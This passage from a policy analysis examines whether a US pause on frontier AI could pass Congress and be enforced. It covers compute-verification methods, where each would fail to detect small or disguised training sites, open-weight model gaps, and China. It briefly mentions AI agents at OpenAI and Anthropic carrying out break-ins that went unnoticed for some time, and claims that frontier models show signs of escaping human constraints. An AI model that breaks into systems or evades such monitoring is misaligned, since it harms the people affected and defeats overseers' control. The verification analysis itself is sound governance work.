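| Senate | 51 (minimum) | 16 | 33% |
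| Senate | 53 | 14 | 30% |

So if every Democrat voted yes, an override would take at most 72 Republicans in the House and 16 in the Senate. Each additional Democratic seat would lower the number by one, and each Democrat who voted no would raise it by one. Even without a veto, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which would take up to nine Republicans.

Only three Republicans signed the September letter. Many more might vote for a bill than would sign a letter, but it is very difficult to persuade more than a quarter of a party to defy its own president. Congress overrode only one of the ten vetoes in Trump's first term.

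A disaster could change this by winning over enough Republicans for an override or by persuading Trump to sign. George W. Bush resisted creating a Department of Homeland Security for months after the September 11 attacks, then proposed one himself. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could overcome Trump's opposition and that legislation was much more likely than people expected.

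Mills also suggested that Democrats could put AI rules into a bill that Congress must pass every year, such as one that funds the government or authorizes defense programs. Overriding a veto would still take a two-thirds vote, but members who cared little about AI might vote for the package to get the rest of it.

Suppose Democrats hold 51 Senate seats and a separate bill on AI testing attracts six Republicans. Its 57 votes would be too few to end a filibuster. If Democrats instead added the same text to a defense bill that 35 Republicans supported, and 15 of them withdrew their support over it, the package would still get 71 votes, enough to override a veto. But some progressives, including Sanders, routinely vote against defense bills. If eight Democrats did so, the total would fall to 63, enough to end a filibuster but not to override a veto.

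Congress overrode only one of Trump's vetoes in his first term, when it passed a defense bill over his objection in January 2021. The House voted 322 to 87 and the Senate 81 to 13. The bill included a law that set up a national program for AI research. Trump had less than three weeks left in office, so Republicans had little to fear from defying him. In 2027 he will have two years left, and Republican negotiators could insist on removing any AI rules before a defense bill reached a final vote.

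## Could a pause be enforced, and would other countries follow?

To enforce a pause, a government has to define which systems it covers, find out who has enough computing power to build them, inspect their work, and punish violations. The American government could probably do all this with the largest American companies, which employ thousands of people who might report a violation. As an essay in Common Dreams pointed out, large data centers also need permits, grid connections, electricity and water, which gives public authorities several ways to stop one.

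Other countries are a much bigger problem. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt, and have drafted a treaty for one.

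### Finding the chips

Most enforcement proposals focus on chips, because training advanced AI takes thousands of them and few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight such proposals. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a data center, and governments could halt production if the tracking failed.

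Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten say researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace most of the rest but would still leave about a million untraced. Those chips are unlikely to be in one place, but nobody can rule out a large hidden cluster.

Satellites can reliably spot a data center, mainly by its cooling equipment, if it draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site with 1,000 chips looks much more like an ordinary building, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. These limits come from a single public analysis, so intelligence agencies may do better, but the analysis assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

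A small hidden site could still break a year-long pause. An H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40 percent of that. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach the Sanders bill's threshold of 10^25 operations in about a month, 1,000 chips in just under ten months, and 100 chips in about eight years. Satellites might well overlook a building with 1,000 chips. But a model just over the threshold would probably be far behind the best ones.

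Scher and colleagues propose a treaty with much stricter limits. It would ban training above 10^24 operations, and nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips would take about five years to reach the training limit. The lower threshold would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and would have escaped the Sanders bill's pause. But inspectors would have to visit many universities and small companies, which makes Max Hodak's objection about surveillance much stronger.

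### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data center, they need to know whether its owner is training a new model or just running an old one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, described six ways to check:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
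- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- spying by national intelligence agencies

A cheater would have to defeat all six methods. If each method missed half of all violations and their failures were independent, together they would miss one in 64. But the failures might not be independent, because a government that could frighten its scientists into silence would weaken both the whistleblower programs and the interviews. The methods that rely on people are also the closest to being ready. Those that rely on hardware need much more research, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-funded state.

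Power meters are a promising way to detect AI training. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the data center's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a meter could pick up this rhythm in at least 96 percent of training runs whose operators did not try to hide them. The best disguise in the study still failed 87 percent of the time over a full day, and in small-scale tests it required roughly two to four times as much computation. But the power data came from a simulation, and other work with a similar rhythm can also trigger a detection.

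*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another method, which would record a coded fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a data center. Inspectors could later ask the owner to show that its declared work would produce the same fingerprints.

The AI Frontiers guest essay *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments needn't wait for any of this technology. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, with permission to read the code, the staff's messages and the records of every experiment. Each country would be showing its secrets to its main rival, but the essay argues that spies can already steal most of them. That is probably true of many research ideas, but a company would still lose something by handing everything over at once, especially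 if the agreement later collapsed and the race resumed.

Intrusive inspections have precedents. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah and American inspectors monitored one in the Soviet Union, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research center on disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. A 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite put the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325. There are surely more now, but an agency could plausibly inspect them all. Inspectors might need to be on site all the time, though, because software changes much faster than a missile factory.

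| Method | What it can detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | New chips that go missing | Chips sold before tracking began |
| Satellite images | Large data centers | Small or well-disguised ones |
| Power meters | Large training runs at known sites | Secret sites, and research on a few chips |
| Traffic fingerprints | Work that doesn't match the owner's declaration | Secret sites |
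| Inspectors inside companies | Banned projects at known companies | Teams working somewhere else |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects of any size | Small, loyal teams |

Detecting a violation only helps if someone responds to it. An American court could dissolve an American company, but no court has comparable power over China. Scher and colleagues suggest sanctions and visa bans, and disrupting the forbidden project if those fail. That last step could be extremely dangerous against a country with nuclear weapons.

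### Better methods that need hardly any chips

A limit on computation doesn't stop people from finding ways to do more with less of it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the technical improvements behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had come up with about half of those improvements using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

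If such improvements halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year, a developer would need only an eighth as much after three years. The hidden site with 1,000 chips would need nearly ten months today to train a model that reaches the Sanders bill's threshold. In three years, it could train an equally capable model in about five weeks without exceeding the legal limit.

But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them, which makes the researchers easier to catch. Scher also lists 28 ways to enforce limits on research itself. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most useful against secret projects. He guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, though he calls that figure speculative.

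Whistleblowers will be less useful as AI agents do more of the research. A secret project that once needed 200 scientists might need only a handful of people and a room full of chips, and the agents are unlikely to report it. This is a reason to start any pause early, because enforcement will probably get harder.

### Models people have already downloaded

A pause would do nothing about misuse of open-weight models that have already been released, because nobody can withdraw them. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page carried a report that one of these models, GLM 5.3, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

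Developers can make their next models less dangerous before publishing them. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the new one was still much better at hacking. Governments could also ban new open-weight releases. The US government considered a ban over the summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

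#### When they would match today's best

If American companies stopped developing AI today and everyone else continued, the effect would depend on how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which only their developers can distribute. Raschka (2026) compared the two in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew each day that no better open-weight model was released.

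Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the gap has averaged four months since January on its own index of general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looked only at hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

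Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The table adds each gap to that date.

| Estimate | Gap | A downloadable model matches Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, at Kimi's release | 64 days | Mid-January 2027 |
| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 months | Early March 2027 |
| Barry, hacking | 6 to 7 months | May or early June 2027 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8 to 10 months | July to early September 2027 |

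This assumes that foreign developers keep their present pace, keep their access to chips and keep publishing their weights, and that American companies keep selling the models they have finished. It also treats Fable 5.2 as the best model in every respect. The leading companies have stronger unreleased models, which would take longer to match.

The scores allow a rough check. Kimi has 31 points to make up. The best closed models gained at most 45 points between early June and early November, or about nine a month. An open-weight model would catch up around mid-February at that speed, or in early June at half that speed. Spring 2027 therefore seems a reasonable guess for general ability, and early summer for hacking.

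Open-weight models will probably reach Fable 5.2's level by then with or without a pause. If American companies kept working, banks and power companies could defend themselves with models several months better than anything a criminal could download. That advantage would disappear during a long American pause unless the foreign developers stopped too.

### Whether China could be slowed or persuaded

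China's developers still depend on the United States in two ways, the first of which is chips. Export controls already restrict sales of the best chips to China, but Chinese companies could use them remotely by renting space in data centers elsewhere. Since 19 November, an American rule has required a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The Washington Sun reported on 3 December that Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual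 defense bill.

Chinese developers also use distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said the US government considers this the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, an American pause would by itself slow China somewhat, since Chinese companies could still copy existing American models but would have no newer ones to learn from.

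After four years of chip controls, a Chinese company can publish a model that trails the American leaders by about two months. A gap that small is evidence against relying on these methods. Tighter controls may delay the next model, but they seem unlikely to stop it.

There is some evidence that Beijing could be persuaded. On 3 November, its economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month, an essay from Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative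 Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a LessWrong post.

Neither the plan nor the essay commits China to slowing down. Safety standards are compatible with rapid development. Chinese leaders could also believe everything in the Qiushi essay and still fear that the United States would cheat on a pause. But the essay weakens the common American argument that Chinese leaders don't care about losing control of AI.

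Chip controls may also make persuasion harder. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that a joint pause was another American attempt to keep China in second place. Anthropic argues instead that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if the United States defends its advantage in computing power. A stronger position helps in a negotiation, particularly if Washington is willing to relax some controls in return for inspections. But Anthropic also benefits when its Chinese competitors have fewer chips.

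### Offers to slow down if others do

By March, Sanders' office had cited Hassabis and Amodei as willing to slow down if others did. In September, Hassabis said the details of Amodei's plan to slow frontier AI development needed refining but its "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

In early December, Amodei restated that he would support a slowdown only if it included China and others could verify it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei opposes a unilateral AI pause unless China joins* (2026). EconoTimes reported that he also said a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but doubted it would last. This was slightly more open to a pause than his November essay, which called one infeasible and undesirable. He still preferred broader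 measures, such as national regulations, chip export controls and limits on distillation.

The two men are describing a coordination problem, in which each side wants everyone to slow down but fears doing so alone. Suppose that two countries each value a joint pause at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between them at 2, and pausing alone at 0. If one country thinks the other will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so pausing is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. A race can therefore continue even if neither country is reckless, and good inspections could end it by making each more confident that the other will pause.

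But if a country values racing alone at 5, it would cheat even if it were certain that the other side had paused. Inspections would then work only alongside penalties large enough to cancel the gain from cheating. Trump's belief that whoever wins superintelligence wins suggests that he values racing alone this highly.

A company that offers to slow down gives up nothing until others meet its conditions, so it is fair to ask what the companies are doing to help meet them. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed their employees' summer petition for an international way to pace AI, as AI Frontiers noted. Either company could do more, for example by letting researchers test power meters in one of its data centers, since Kimpson and colleagues had only simulated data.

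### International agreements so far

No international agreement limits how powerful an AI system can be. On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He can't compel anyone to take part, and the Trump administration had already rejected new global governance in September.

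Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The alerts could be useful, given how long OpenAI and Anthropic took to notice their own agents' break-ins. But the document sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign it.

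An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought persuading rivals to slow down might be harder than Cold War arms control. A simpler deal might be easier to reach. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post, proposes that the United States and China limit only how many gigawatts of new data centers each can build. Satellites could check most of that without inspectors, but the limit would not address existing data centers or more efficient methods.

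The two governments already hold talks on AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, recommends using them to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI's abilities and to prepare ways to verify an agreement. This has a better chance than a treaty while Trump is president because it would not commit either country to a pause. A later treaty would also need much of the same work.
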